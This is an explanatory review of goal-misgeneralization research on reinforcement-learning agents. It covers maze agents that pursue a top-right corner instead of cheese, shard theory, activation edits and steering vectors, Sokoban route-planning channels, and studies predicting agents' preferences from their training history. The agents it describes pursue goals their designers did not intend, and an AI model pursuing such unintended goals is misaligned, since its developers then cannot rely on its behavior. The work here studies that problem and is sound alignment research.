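Mini and colleagues conclude that the 5×5 agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it follows. This fits shard theory, a proposal that reinforcement learning produces "shards," separate influences on decisions, each active in particular contexts. On this view, a cheese shard and a top-right shard compete at the decision square, and the cheese shard is stronger in situations like those where the agent found cheese during training. The theory also guided some of the researchers' forecasts before the experiments.

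The researchers suggested a single utility function that could produce some of the same behavior. Under this function, the agent receives value on every turn according to how close it is to the top-right corner, plus a fixed amount for touching the cheese. It discounts later value and doesn't know that touching the cheese ends the level. Such an agent would fetch cheese near the corner, because it would lose little value on the way, but would often ignore cheese far from the corner. The researchers doubted that this function would fit the details of the behavior, but thought it deserved a fair test.

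The agent's habit of going for the cheese only when nearby doesn't settle the matter either, because two fixed-value goals could produce the same behavior. Each step into the cheese branch takes the agent one step closer to the cheese and one step farther from the corner. An agent that prefers the corner at the decision square may therefore prefer the cheese if it starts deep enough in the branch. Its vector field would show arrows leading to the cheese nearby and away from it farther out, just as it would if a cheese shard became active near the cheese.

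If an agent entered the cheese branch and then turned back for the corner without having made a random mistake, that would be clearer evidence for shards, because no agent with fixed goals and constant discounting would plan that route. The researchers suspect that the 5×5 agent's priorities may shift in this way as it moves. Statistics about a single choice at the decision square can't show such a shift, but vector fields could, because they include the squares inside the branch.

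The debate also concerns what training selects for. A defender of shard theory argued in a comment under the forum post that the agent could not have learned the goal "go to the top-right 5×5 corner", because an agent with that goal would not have earned full reward. The cheese could be on any open square in that region. If the region has 12 open squares and the agent passes over five of them before stopping, it gets the cheese in only five levels out of 12. The 5×5 agent got the cheese in nearly every training level, so it must have learned something more.

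This is a good argument against the corner being the agent's only goal. It doesn't apply to the fixed-corner agent, for which going to the corner square always earned the full reward. It also doesn't rule out a combined goal, such as "go toward the top right, and get the cheese if it is close." That policy would have earned full reward in training and still ignored distant cheese in the test.

The same commenter also argued that if training put reward before everything else, it would have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese. But reward in training depended only on levels with cheese in the top-right region, and many policies that do well on those levels behave differently elsewhere. Another reader questioned whether anyone held the view being criticized, since it would imply that networks simply memorize their training data.

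Another critic of the shard interpretation thought the network was too weak to support conclusions about more capable agents. This critic predicted that a stronger learning method, or training with cheese in a second corner too, would produce an agent that reliably found cheese, and that the apparent shards would largely disappear. One of the researchers replied that the network had more than enough capacity for its task. A version with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training, and networks trained on other regions behaved similarly.

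The reply addresses the network's size but not the variety of its training. An agent with ample capacity can still fail to learn to look for cheese in the bottom-left corner of a large maze if there was never any cheese there during training. To test this, researchers could train the same network with cheese on 25 squares scattered across the maze instead of 25 squares in one corner. If that agent went to the cheese from everywhere, the 5×5 agent's mixture of goals would be the result of where the cheese had been, and a larger network trained with cheese in the same corner might well learn the same mixture.

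## What the maze network computes inside

The arrows and regressions describe the 5×5 agent's choices, but not how its network produces them. Researchers can also read the numbers the network computes before choosing an action, change some of them and watch where the mouse goes. If the mouse's moves depend on a location stored inside the network, changing the stored location should change its route.

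### Channels and activations

The network has 3.5 million adjustable numbers and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies small filters at every position of its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, which is like a coarse map of the image. The numbers in a channel are called activations, and the network computes new ones for every image.

Mini and colleagues focused on a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations. The game grid is 25 by 25 squares, so each activation covers an area about 1.5 squares wide and 1.5 squares high. After the last convolutional layer, fully connected layers combine activations from the whole map into action probabilities.

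### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers moved the cheese around a maze and looked at how each channel's activations changed. Channel 55's activations were positive at the cheese and slightly negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved with the cheese. They found ten more channels that visibly tracked the cheese.

A channel might respond to cheese without affecting the mouse's moves. To test whether the eleven channels affect them, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of all eleven with those from another maze. If the channels convey only the position of the cheese, a swap between mazes with cheese in the same position should not affect the mouse's moves. A swap from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other position.

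In 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the swap changed that action in 11% of cases.

We shouldn't expect the first figure to be near 100%, because two cheese positions can require the same first move and the agent often ignores the cheese. The 11% is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Either the channels carry some information besides the cheese's position, or combining activations from two mazes disturbs the network.

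Mini and colleagues also measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. For comparison, they swapped eleven channels chosen at random from the others.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese changed the effect of swapping the cheese channels but made little difference for the others. Even with the cheese in the same place, swapping the cheese channels had a larger effect than swapping the others. The researchers had expected stronger results. They suspect that they had picked channels with a large influence on behavior in general, and they point out that an average over all squares can hide big changes at a few important ones.

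### Sending the mouse somewhere else

In a more direct test, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they chose after trying several on one maze. The mouse often walked to the place in the maze that matched the activation's position and ignored the real cheese.

This edit marks a place but contains no direction. To get there, the mouse needs different moves on different squares, which the rest of the network has to compute from the walls. A fixed tendency to go up and right can't explain that. The result shows that the network can turn a marked location into at least part of a route, but it doesn't show that the network stores the top-right corner in the same way.

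The edit works only some of the time. To measure how well it works, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from their mazes, targeted each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. The difference compounds with each step, so over a 20-step route, editing all eleven channels makes a mistake-free run about four times as likely.

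Putting real cheese on the target square worked even better, so the network must also respond to cheese in ways that the eleven channels don't capture.

The edit also succeeded less often when the target square was farther from the route between the start and the top-right corner. The mouse was less likely to reach those squares even without an edit, and on average the edit improved its chances at every distance. When the researchers swapped in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. An edited activation therefore acts much like cheese, which the mouse also tends to ignore when it is far from the top-right corner.

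### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also changed all 32,768 activations at once. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start both times, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. The difference is the "cheese vector," which they then subtracted from the network's activations at every later step.

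Subtracting the vector at the mouse's starting square, where the researchers computed it, trivially gives the activations for a maze without cheese. They subtracted the same vector at every other square too, where it was not guaranteed to work. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of moving toward the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector did not raise that probability by a comparable amount.

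Turner constructed a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by subtracting the activations for a maze from those for the same maze with a corridor added that reaches the image's top-right corner. The mouse and the cheese were in the same places in both mazes.

Adding the top-right vector often draws the mouse to the maze's top-right corner, including in mazes where it would otherwise stop at a dead end. In the test on 100 mazes, adding it made the move toward the corner more likely at the decision square. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

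Turner's trials with different strengths are evidence that the vector isn't just a push up and to the right. In one maze, half the vector had a minor effect and the full vector a strong one. At ten times its normal strength, however, the vector left most of the mouse's moves unchanged, and at twenty times it made the mouse more likely to go down or left. The effect of a simple push should have kept growing with its strength. But activations that large are far from any that occurred in training, so the failure at high strengths may only mean that the network had broken down.

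Turner also applied vectors from one maze to another. A vector from one large maze sent the mouse to the corner of a second. In a third maze, it acted more like an instruction to "go up and then right", and the mouse didn't quite reach the corner. This is the best evidence for a directional component, though it comes from a single maze.

In a larger maze, a vector from a very small maze led the mouse competently to the central part, which a push up and right would not do. Small mazes have a border around them, so their corners lie near the middle of the image, and the vector may have carried over that position in the image.

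Subtracting the top-right vector has almost no effect, and Turner could not explain why. Mini and colleagues later suggested that adding the vector raises the priority of going to the top right. If so, subtracting it should lower that priority.

Both vectors may change which features of the maze the network responds to. This would explain why the cheese vector works only when subtracted and the top-right vector only when added. Subtracting the cheese vector would remove the network's signal that cheese is present, but adding it would do little because the network has already detected the cheese. Adding the top-right vector would signal a corridor that the maze lacks, and subtracting it would do little because there is no such signal to remove. Nobody has tested this explanation for the top-right vector.

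### Belief or motive

A reader raised a similar question about channel 55 in a comment on the forum post by Mini and colleagues. The reader asked why they called the channel part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it could instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief whether or not the agent wants cheese.

One of the researchers replied that "motivation" was shorthand for the parts of the network that attract the agent to a place that normally moves with the cheese. By this definition, one way to change the motivation is to change where the cheese appears to be. The reader accepted that a motive must consist of simple computations, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control an agent that makes complicated plans.

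The objection is sound, and the other experiments support it. The cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, whereas a reduced interest in cheese should carry over to cheese anywhere. In several mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. And if the vector encoded how much the agent wants cheese, adding it should make the agent go farther out of its way to reach cheese.

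An edit to a motive would instead change how far the agent detours for cheese, wherever the cheese is, without changing the cheese's apparent location. None of the published edits to the 5×5 agent clearly does this.

Whether channel 55 holds a belief or part of a motive matters less for deciding between a bias and a target. In either case, it holds a location that the agent's moves depend on, which a pure directional bias would not need.

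### "Go up" and "go right" near the output

Late in the network, the signals look much more like a directional bias. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examined the last convolutional layer of the same agent. The study started with two mazes that differed in one piece of wall, so that the mouse had to go up for the cheese in one and right in the other. Each maze appeared in four rotations, for eight versions in total. The activations of channel 121 summed to more than 35 in the two versions where the way to the cheese led up, and to 10.4 or less in the other six.

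The study then used two sets of 1,000 mazes, all 25×25 squares, with the mouse at the decision square and a total above 30 in channel 121. In one set, the cheese was in the top-right 5×5 region, as in training, and in the other it was outside that region.

| Where "up" led, and the mouse's likeliest move | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| To the cheese, and the mouse went up | 99.5% | 34.7% |
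| To the cheese, and the mouse did not go up | 0% | 4.4% |
| To the corner, and the mouse went up | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| To the corner, and the mouse did not go up | 0.3% | 0.5% |

When the cheese was in the training region, a high total almost always meant the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes, but in most of them that led toward the corner. According to the study, the two sets are not fully comparable, because the decision square tends to be closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region.

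Channel 73 does the same for "right." When its total was high and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes. Going right led to the corner in about two-thirds of those mazes.

To test whether channel 121 causes upward moves, the study set all the channel's activations to zero. It placed the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the agent seldom needs to go up to reach it. The mazes were 15 by 15 because the agent hardly ever found cheese in that corner of the largest mazes. Across 1,000 mazes, the edit raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The edited agent found cheese that the original missed in 15.7% of the mazes and missed cheese that the original found in 3.5%. If these differences were due only to chance, the two percentages should have been about equal.

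Any network that controls this mouse has to end in signals for up, down, left and right, because those are the moves available. Even a network that planned every route perfectly would contain a "go up" signal, and zeroing it would reduce upward moves. So fewer upward moves after zeroing don't establish that the agent has an upward bias, or that removing part of one helped. To tell a bias from a target, we need to know what makes the signal strong.

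The table shows that in all 2,000 mazes, the way up led to either the cheese or the corner. A standing preference for "up" would also be strong on decision squares where up leads only to a wall, to a dead end or back toward the start, and such squares can't be rare in mazes with so many detours. Channel 121 must therefore depend on the layout, including parts beyond the next square.

The last layer also contains signals for the other directions. Of the ten channels that differed most between the original two mazes, the study labeled some "left" and others "down." It confirmed only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes, so the other labels are provisional. If they are correct, they are consistent with the agent often having to move away from the corner to reach it.

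These results leave open what in the earlier layers makes channel 121 respond to the corner route in some mazes and to the cheese route in others. The study found that the computation is spread over many channels. In one maze, zeroing 16 of the most important ones changed many of the arrows, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

### Choosing among several objects

A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town followed up the maze research in Heist, another Procgen game. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. According to the thesis's summary, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, some channels in the network's first layer each detected one kind of object. In later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all the objects, at different strengths.

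In the thesis, the experimenter put this agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks. Each arm held one object, and the objects changed places between trials. The agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. When the experimenter added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent went for the green key first in 94%.

The edit added the same number everywhere, so it couldn't indicate a direction, and the green key wasn't always in the same arm. The edit must have changed which object the agent went for, while the network still found the way there. This is evidence that the agent was following visible cues and finding routes to them, rather than being drawn to a fixed place.

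The thesis also reports how accurately simple classifiers, trained on each layer's activations, identified the current target and the direction of the next move. Accuracy for the target fell from 99.3% in the third convolutional layer to 76.8% in the second fully connected layer, while accuracy for the direction rose only from 63.6% to 67.3%. The network seems to identify an object before choosing a move, though the rise in accuracy for the direction is too small to show this by itself.

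### A network that builds routes

The clearest account of how a network turns a target into a direction comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) examines an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner or model of the game's rules.

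The agent's network has three layers with 32 channels each. Unlike the maze network, it has memory, and it runs through its layers three times before every move. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as "path channels," which together form a map of the intended route. In a path channel for "right," a high activation on a square means a box or the player will later move right from that square.

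To test this classification, the researchers erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels erased.

The network also contains four channels that give only the next move, one for each direction. When the researchers edited these to indicate a different move, the agent made that move 99.7% of the time. Editing the channels for the future paths of boxes and the player worked 88.1% of the time.

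Those four channels carry a "go up" signal that controls the agent almost completely. The network derives this signal from the route on its map, so someone who found only the channels would be wrong to call it an upward bias. Channel 121 in the maze network may also carry a signal derived from a map, but nobody has found that map.

Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the route forms. The network marks short path segments next to the boxes and the target squares. Filters then extend each segment by a square or so at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the segments meet. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked segment and erase it. If two routes remain, the stronger one suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes in place.

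The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the extending filters 1.4 times as strong, which helps the network keep longer paths. They studied one network in detail and found the main parts of the mechanism in four others they had trained separately.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested how such plans affect whole routes. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same place and edited a similar agent's activations to mark the long one. When the agent had to walk the route, edits to the last layer made it solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random edits of the same size. When it had to push a box along the route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

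The experiments used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, so a preference for one direction can't explain the agent's success.

These agents pursued the goal they were rewarded for, so they are not cases of goal misgeneralization. They show that reinforcement learning can produce a network that computes routes without being designed to. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent whose network is more like the maze agent's, but they leave open whether typical agents learn to plan in typical environments.

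The maze network probably can't build a whole route in the same way. A convolutional layer passes information only between neighboring positions. If the filters are 3×3, as is usual in this design, the 15 layers together can carry information across about 27 squares of the largest maze, which is not far enough to trace an 88-step route square by square. The fully connected layers at the end receive information from the whole image, but there are too few of them to trace the rest of the route.

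However, the mouse doesn't need the whole route at once, because it sees a new image after every move and only has to choose the right branch at the next fork. The network might do this by detecting nearby dead ends and combining that information with a rough estimate of where the corner or the cheese is. This method would often lead to the corner and sometimes fail in large mazes, as the 5×5 agent does, but nobody has yet traced it through the network's layers.

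## Predicting behavior from training history instead of from a goal

Someone who knows the 5×5 agent's training history might predict its choices without looking inside the network or deciding what its goal is. On this view, the agent's apparent goal is a set of learned responses to features that went with reward. In training, the agent always found its reward at the cheese and in the top-right part of the maze, so both should attract it in a new maze. Adding that it "wants" the corner would not improve the prediction.

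Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, similarly reject "goal realism", the idea that a trained network contains an inner goal that explains its behavior. In reply to comments, they wrote that they did not mean to deny that goals will describe some AI systems well, so the disagreement is mainly about which description predicts more.

### What would count for each side

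The advantage of naming a goal is brevity. "The top-right corner" gives a predicted first step on every square of every maze. A list of features gives predictions only when combined with information about how strongly the agent responds to each feature and how well it finds routes.

Researchers have to infer an agent's goal from what it does in new situations, the same situations the goal is supposed to predict. The training data, however, are available before any test.

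The two accounts often agree. Both predict that the fixed-corner agent will walk to the corner of an ordinary maze, since the corner is its apparent goal and also where the reward always was during training. Both also predict that the 5×5 agent will get cheese near the corner.

The two explanations predict different behavior when only some of the familiar features are present. An agent with a single goal should pursue it as reliably in a strange layout as in a familiar one, provided the route is no harder to find. An agent that has learned responses to features should pursue the rewarded object less reliably as the situation looks less like training, and should be partly attracted to things that share only some of that object's features.

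Another test compares two agents that perform equally well on the same final task but were trained differently before it. If they behave differently in new situations, the final task isn't enough to predict what they will do. Someone who explains behavior by goals can say that the two agents have different goals, but only after seeing them behave differently.

### Which features an agent learns

Training history alone isn't enough to predict how the CoinRun agent will behave when the coin is moved, because the coin, the end wall and moving right were all correlated with reward during training. Predicting its behavior also requires some account of which features a network learns.

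*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, suggests that training favors simple goals because they fix fewer of a network's adjustable numbers. In a network with three such numbers, if a goal fixes only one, the networks that pursue it form a surface in three-dimensional space. If a goal fixes two, they form a line. A training process that wanders through the space is more likely to reach the surface than the line.

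The post uses this to explain why the CoinRun agent learned "go to the end of the level" and not "pick up the coin and go to the end". According to a footnote, "always travel to the right" would have worked equally well in training. By the post's reasoning, the agent should have learned that rule instead, since it needs no information about where the level ends. The agent's behavior beyond the permeable wall fits that rule. But nobody has measured how many parameters each rule fixes, and the post proposes experiments but runs none.

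Counting the rules that fit the training data is not a good way to predict an agent's behavior. A vast number of strange rules would fit a set of levels in which 2% of the coins are out of place, yet agents trained on such levels missed far fewer coins than agents trained with every coin in its usual place.

A reader of the post suggested looking at the order in which a network learns things. Once an agent earns most of the reward by moving right, it has little left to gain from recognizing coins. This idea has since been properly tested, though not in CoinRun.

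### Forecasts for the 5×5 agent

In early 2023, Alex Turner (username TurnTrout) invited readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to forecast what the study of the 5×5 agent would find. The team had finished its first round of experiments but had not published the results. One forecaster had discussed the results with the team.

The post described the network and its training, including where the cheese appeared, and said that the agent reliably got the cheese in training. Readers then had to predict what the agent would do when the cheese was elsewhere, which features of a maze would matter and how the network might work. They also gave probabilities for statements about the network's goals and about how easily researchers could edit it. The exercise tested how much people could predict from training history, although they could also reason about goals.

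Most forecasters expected the mouse to be drawn toward the top right and, to some extent, toward nearby cheese, but they proposed different mechanisms. One suggested local filters that push the mouse up and right near the bottom-left corner and pull it in near the top-right corner, with other filters discouraging moves into obstacles. This is close to a directional bias with local obstacle avoidance. Another expected the mouse to go straight to the cheese in small mazes, but to go to the top-right region first in large ones and search for the cheese there.

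A third forecaster expected the mouse to head for the top-right region, turn toward the cheese, be drawn back toward the region and end up stuck between the two. This forecaster mentions earlier work on a Heist agent, so the comment may have been written after the maze results came out.

Five forecasters also gave probabilities for whether the network had a single goal that it planned for, several goals active in different contexts, or something stranger.

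| Expected behavior or mechanism | Single goal | Several goals | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the top right, or to cheese within about five squares | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Spreads information outward from the cheese, with "top right first" as a competing rule | 0.5% | No figure | 99% |
| Local filters push and pull toward the top right | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Starts with a fixed rule to go up and right | 10% | 20% | 70% |
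| Wavers between the region and the cheese | 80% | 15% | 5% |

TurnTrout promised a retrospective with the team's own answers, but no one appears to have published scores for the forecasts. The results post says only that recent forecasters had expected the network not to have a single goal. That expectation matches four of the five rows and the team's conclusion, which other researchers dispute.

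Several forecasts can be checked against the published results. One person gave a 90% chance that the agent would get the cheese more often when it was closer to the top-right square in a straight line, and the decision-square regression supported this. The forecaster who expected a five-square limit thought that only straight-line distance to the cheese would matter, not path length. That was wrong, because lengthening the path alone made the agent much less likely to pursue the cheese. The agent also sometimes left cheese only three squares away.

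The forecaster who expected the agent to search in large mazes was 75% confident that it would usually fail to find cheese in the top-left and bottom-right corners of those mazes. This was correct for the bottom-right corner, since *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* found that the agent hardly ever got cheese there in the largest mazes. The forecaster was also 75% confident that no easy edit would send the agent to those two corners even a third of the time. One of the researchers later estimated offhand that the success rate was about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

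The local-filter forecast fits the agent's behavior in a maze without inner walls, where the arrows pointed clearly to the upper right only near edges and corners. But it doesn't explain how the agent follows corridors left and down in ordinary mazes.

As for wavering, nobody has published a count of runs in which the mouse went back and forth between the cheese and the corner.

These forecasts show that people who knew the training could anticipate the rough pattern of behavior. They aren't evidence that training history predicts behavior better than goals do, because the forecasters freely used both. A reader also pointed out at the time that forecasters can explain away a wrong forecast and keep their assumptions unless they say what they would expect if those assumptions were false.

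### Agents with known preferences and known histories

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared agents that differed only in which objects had earned them reward. The mazes are 8-by-8 grids in which each cell has a one-in-five chance of being a wall. The agent and a colored object, such as a red cross, start on random open cells. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step, and the episode ends after 200 steps.

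They trained one agent for each combination of three colors and four shapes, 12 in all. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which could be red or black and have any of the four shapes. This produced another 96 agents, for a total of 108.

Each test maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither. They used 24 objects, including some with a color or shape that had never earned any agent a reward. Each agent played 100 mazes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

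Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. Leaving aside mazes where the agent reached neither object, the probability that it chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))),

where s_A and s_B are the scores. If A's score is one point above B's, the agent chooses A 73% of the time. If B's is also one point above C's, the agent must choose A over C 88% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could not fit any set of scores.

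For each agent, they calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure covers 298 agents, including 190 additional ones that Brown and Young trained, many of them in mazes with a second object that gave no reward.

By this standard the agents have coherent preferences, as we would expect if they had goals. The rival account also predicts coherent preferences, because if an agent's attraction to an object is just its attraction to the color plus its attraction to the shape, every object has a score.

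### What earlier training leaves behind

The agents' preferences depended on their whole training, not just the last stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward in the second stage.

Earlier training could also block later learning. An agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent could already earn reward by going to anything red, while the second had to learn what a red cross looks like. Reversing the order of the two stages often changed the final preferences when the objects shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they didn't.

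Shape usually mattered more than color, and crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest effect, perhaps because the walls were also black.

If the same blocking happens within a single training stage, an early habit of moving right could explain why the CoinRun agent ignores coins. Brown and Young tested blocking only between stages, so this remains a guess.

### Latent policy gradients

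Brown and Young predict preferences with a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten and simulates how training would change those ten. They are called "latent" because nobody measures them directly.

Each object has a list φ of ten entries, one for each color and shape, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value to the simulated agent is

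v = φ · Sw,

where w holds the ten changing numbers. S is a fixed table that says how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature spreads to others. When only the goal object is present, the simulated agent reaches it with probability P = e^v/(1 + e^v).

Training is simulated as 100 small changes to w, each in the direction that most increases

J = P + τh(P).

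Here h(P) is the entropy of P, which is largest when P is one half. The entropy term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. If the simulation runs until nothing changes, the goal's value settles at 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, the value is 1.43 and the success rate is about 81%. The next stage of training starts from the previous stage's final w.

A simplified case shows how this produces the effects described above. Suppose every feature's value starts at zero, all the values are learned equally fast, and updates to one feature don't spread to others. Suppose also that training raises the goal object's value to 2, dividing any shortfall equally between the object's color and its shape.

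| Training | Red | Cross | Blue | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the red cross already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. It needs only one more point, so red and cross gain half a point each. If offered a black cross and a red ring, an agent with this history would choose the ring 73% of the time. An agent trained only on the red cross would choose each equally often, even though both agents had the same final task.

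With the real table S, some features are learned faster than others. When values start at zero, a red cross gains about twice as much value from its shape as from its color, while a red diamond gains slightly more from its color. The trained agents showed the same pattern.

### How well training history predicts

The method has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Once they are fixed, the method can predict a new agent's preferences from just the list of objects in its training. Brown and Young tested this by fitting the numbers on one kind of training and using them to predict the results of another.

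The table gives the prediction error as KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities of reaching one object, the other or neither match the observed frequencies exactly.

| Method | Fitted and tested on all agents | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without a distracting object, tested with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
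| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method's error was 51% lower than that of guessing for two-stage training, which was not used to fit the method, and 58% lower for training with a distracting object. Brown and Young do not report the percentage of correct choices for these two tests. On all the agents together, using data that was part of the fitting, the method picked the more frequently reached object 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% when the calculation leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

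Ignoring the order of the stages barely increased the error on the full data, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Ignoring the earlier stage increased the error much more. Predicting an agent's choices from its whole training would therefore work better than assuming that its goal is whatever it last learned to pursue.

A goal inferred from the agent's own choices predicts behavior better than either. When Brown and Young fitted a separate score for every object and agent, the error on the full data fell to 0.092. This took 7,152 fitted numbers, and the scores had an advantage because they were tested on the same choices they were fitted to. Predictions from training history used 57 numbers and achieved about 79% of the scores' improvement over guessing.

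Training history doesn't predict new behavior quite as well as a goal does here. But the scores summarize an agent's preferences after researchers have watched it choose, while the simulation gives a good estimate of those preferences beforehand. An agent's preferences can also be consistent and still result from which features went with reward in training.

### Every option was a visible object

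Brown and Young's results come from one network design and one training algorithm, with a single run for each training sequence. The agents could be scored only for reaching objects they could see, which is a bigger limitation for determining whether they learned a directional bias or a navigational target.

The agent and the object started in random places, so no direction or location was associated with reward in training. If an agent still tended to move right, it would reach whichever object was on the right, and over 100 random mazes this tendency would favor neither object. An agent that went to an empty corner and stayed there would count as reaching neither object, as would one that got stuck against a wall.

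The experiment therefore didn't test for a preference for a direction or an unmarked place. To do so, researchers could train agents with the red cross always in the top-right corner, then put the cross elsewhere and leave the corner empty. The simulation would need an extra feature for the corner, and another for rightward moves to cover a directional bias. It is unknown how quickly a network learns those features compared with colors and shapes.

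## Other reported cases put through the same tests

Brown and Young's agents could choose only between visible objects. Most other published cases of goal misgeneralization also involve visible objects, and in several of them the objects are in random positions. The object's direction from the agent then changes with each new level, which makes a directional bias easier to rule out than in CoinRun or the corner mazes. Randomizing the object's position has much the same effect as displacing the agent's start.

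### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. They then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem, which matched the original target's color, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape, both randomly placed. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

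A mouse biased toward moving up and right would take whichever object lay on its way. It should have reached the gem in about 51 of the 102 mazes, but the trained agent did so in about 91. A fixed destination can't explain the result either, since neither object had a fixed position.

This agent has a navigational target, even though it finds that target by reacting to yellow pixels. The color determines the destination in each maze, and the agent changes its moves to suit the layout. The yellow patch marks the gem's location but not the route to it. If the mouse simply moved toward the color, it would get stuck at the first wall in between, but it usually found its way through corridors that often lead away from the gem at first.

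The 89% figure is a less reliable measure of how much the agent prefers color to shape. In a maze with only one route between any two squares, the gem sometimes lies on the way to the red line, so even an agent heading for the line would touch the gem first. Langosco and colleagues mention excluding only mazes where the line lies on the way to the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found another problem when they repeated the experiment. The game shrinks its picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. An agent with no preference might go to whichever object it can see, and pick at random when it can see both or neither. If the objects disappear independently, this agent would choose the gem in 65% of runs. Visibility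 could therefore account for part of the preference, but probably not all of it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed both problems. They redrew the objects in pure colors that survive the shrinking and used only 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, so that the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training then took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

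In each main experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels. An agent heading for a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, even though their training differed only in the random seed.

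A computer stores an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid, and training does not favor either one. If the agent relies on the green grid, it cannot detect a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem.

To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave agents a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background. About half the agents preferred each color. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so shape probably affected its choices too.

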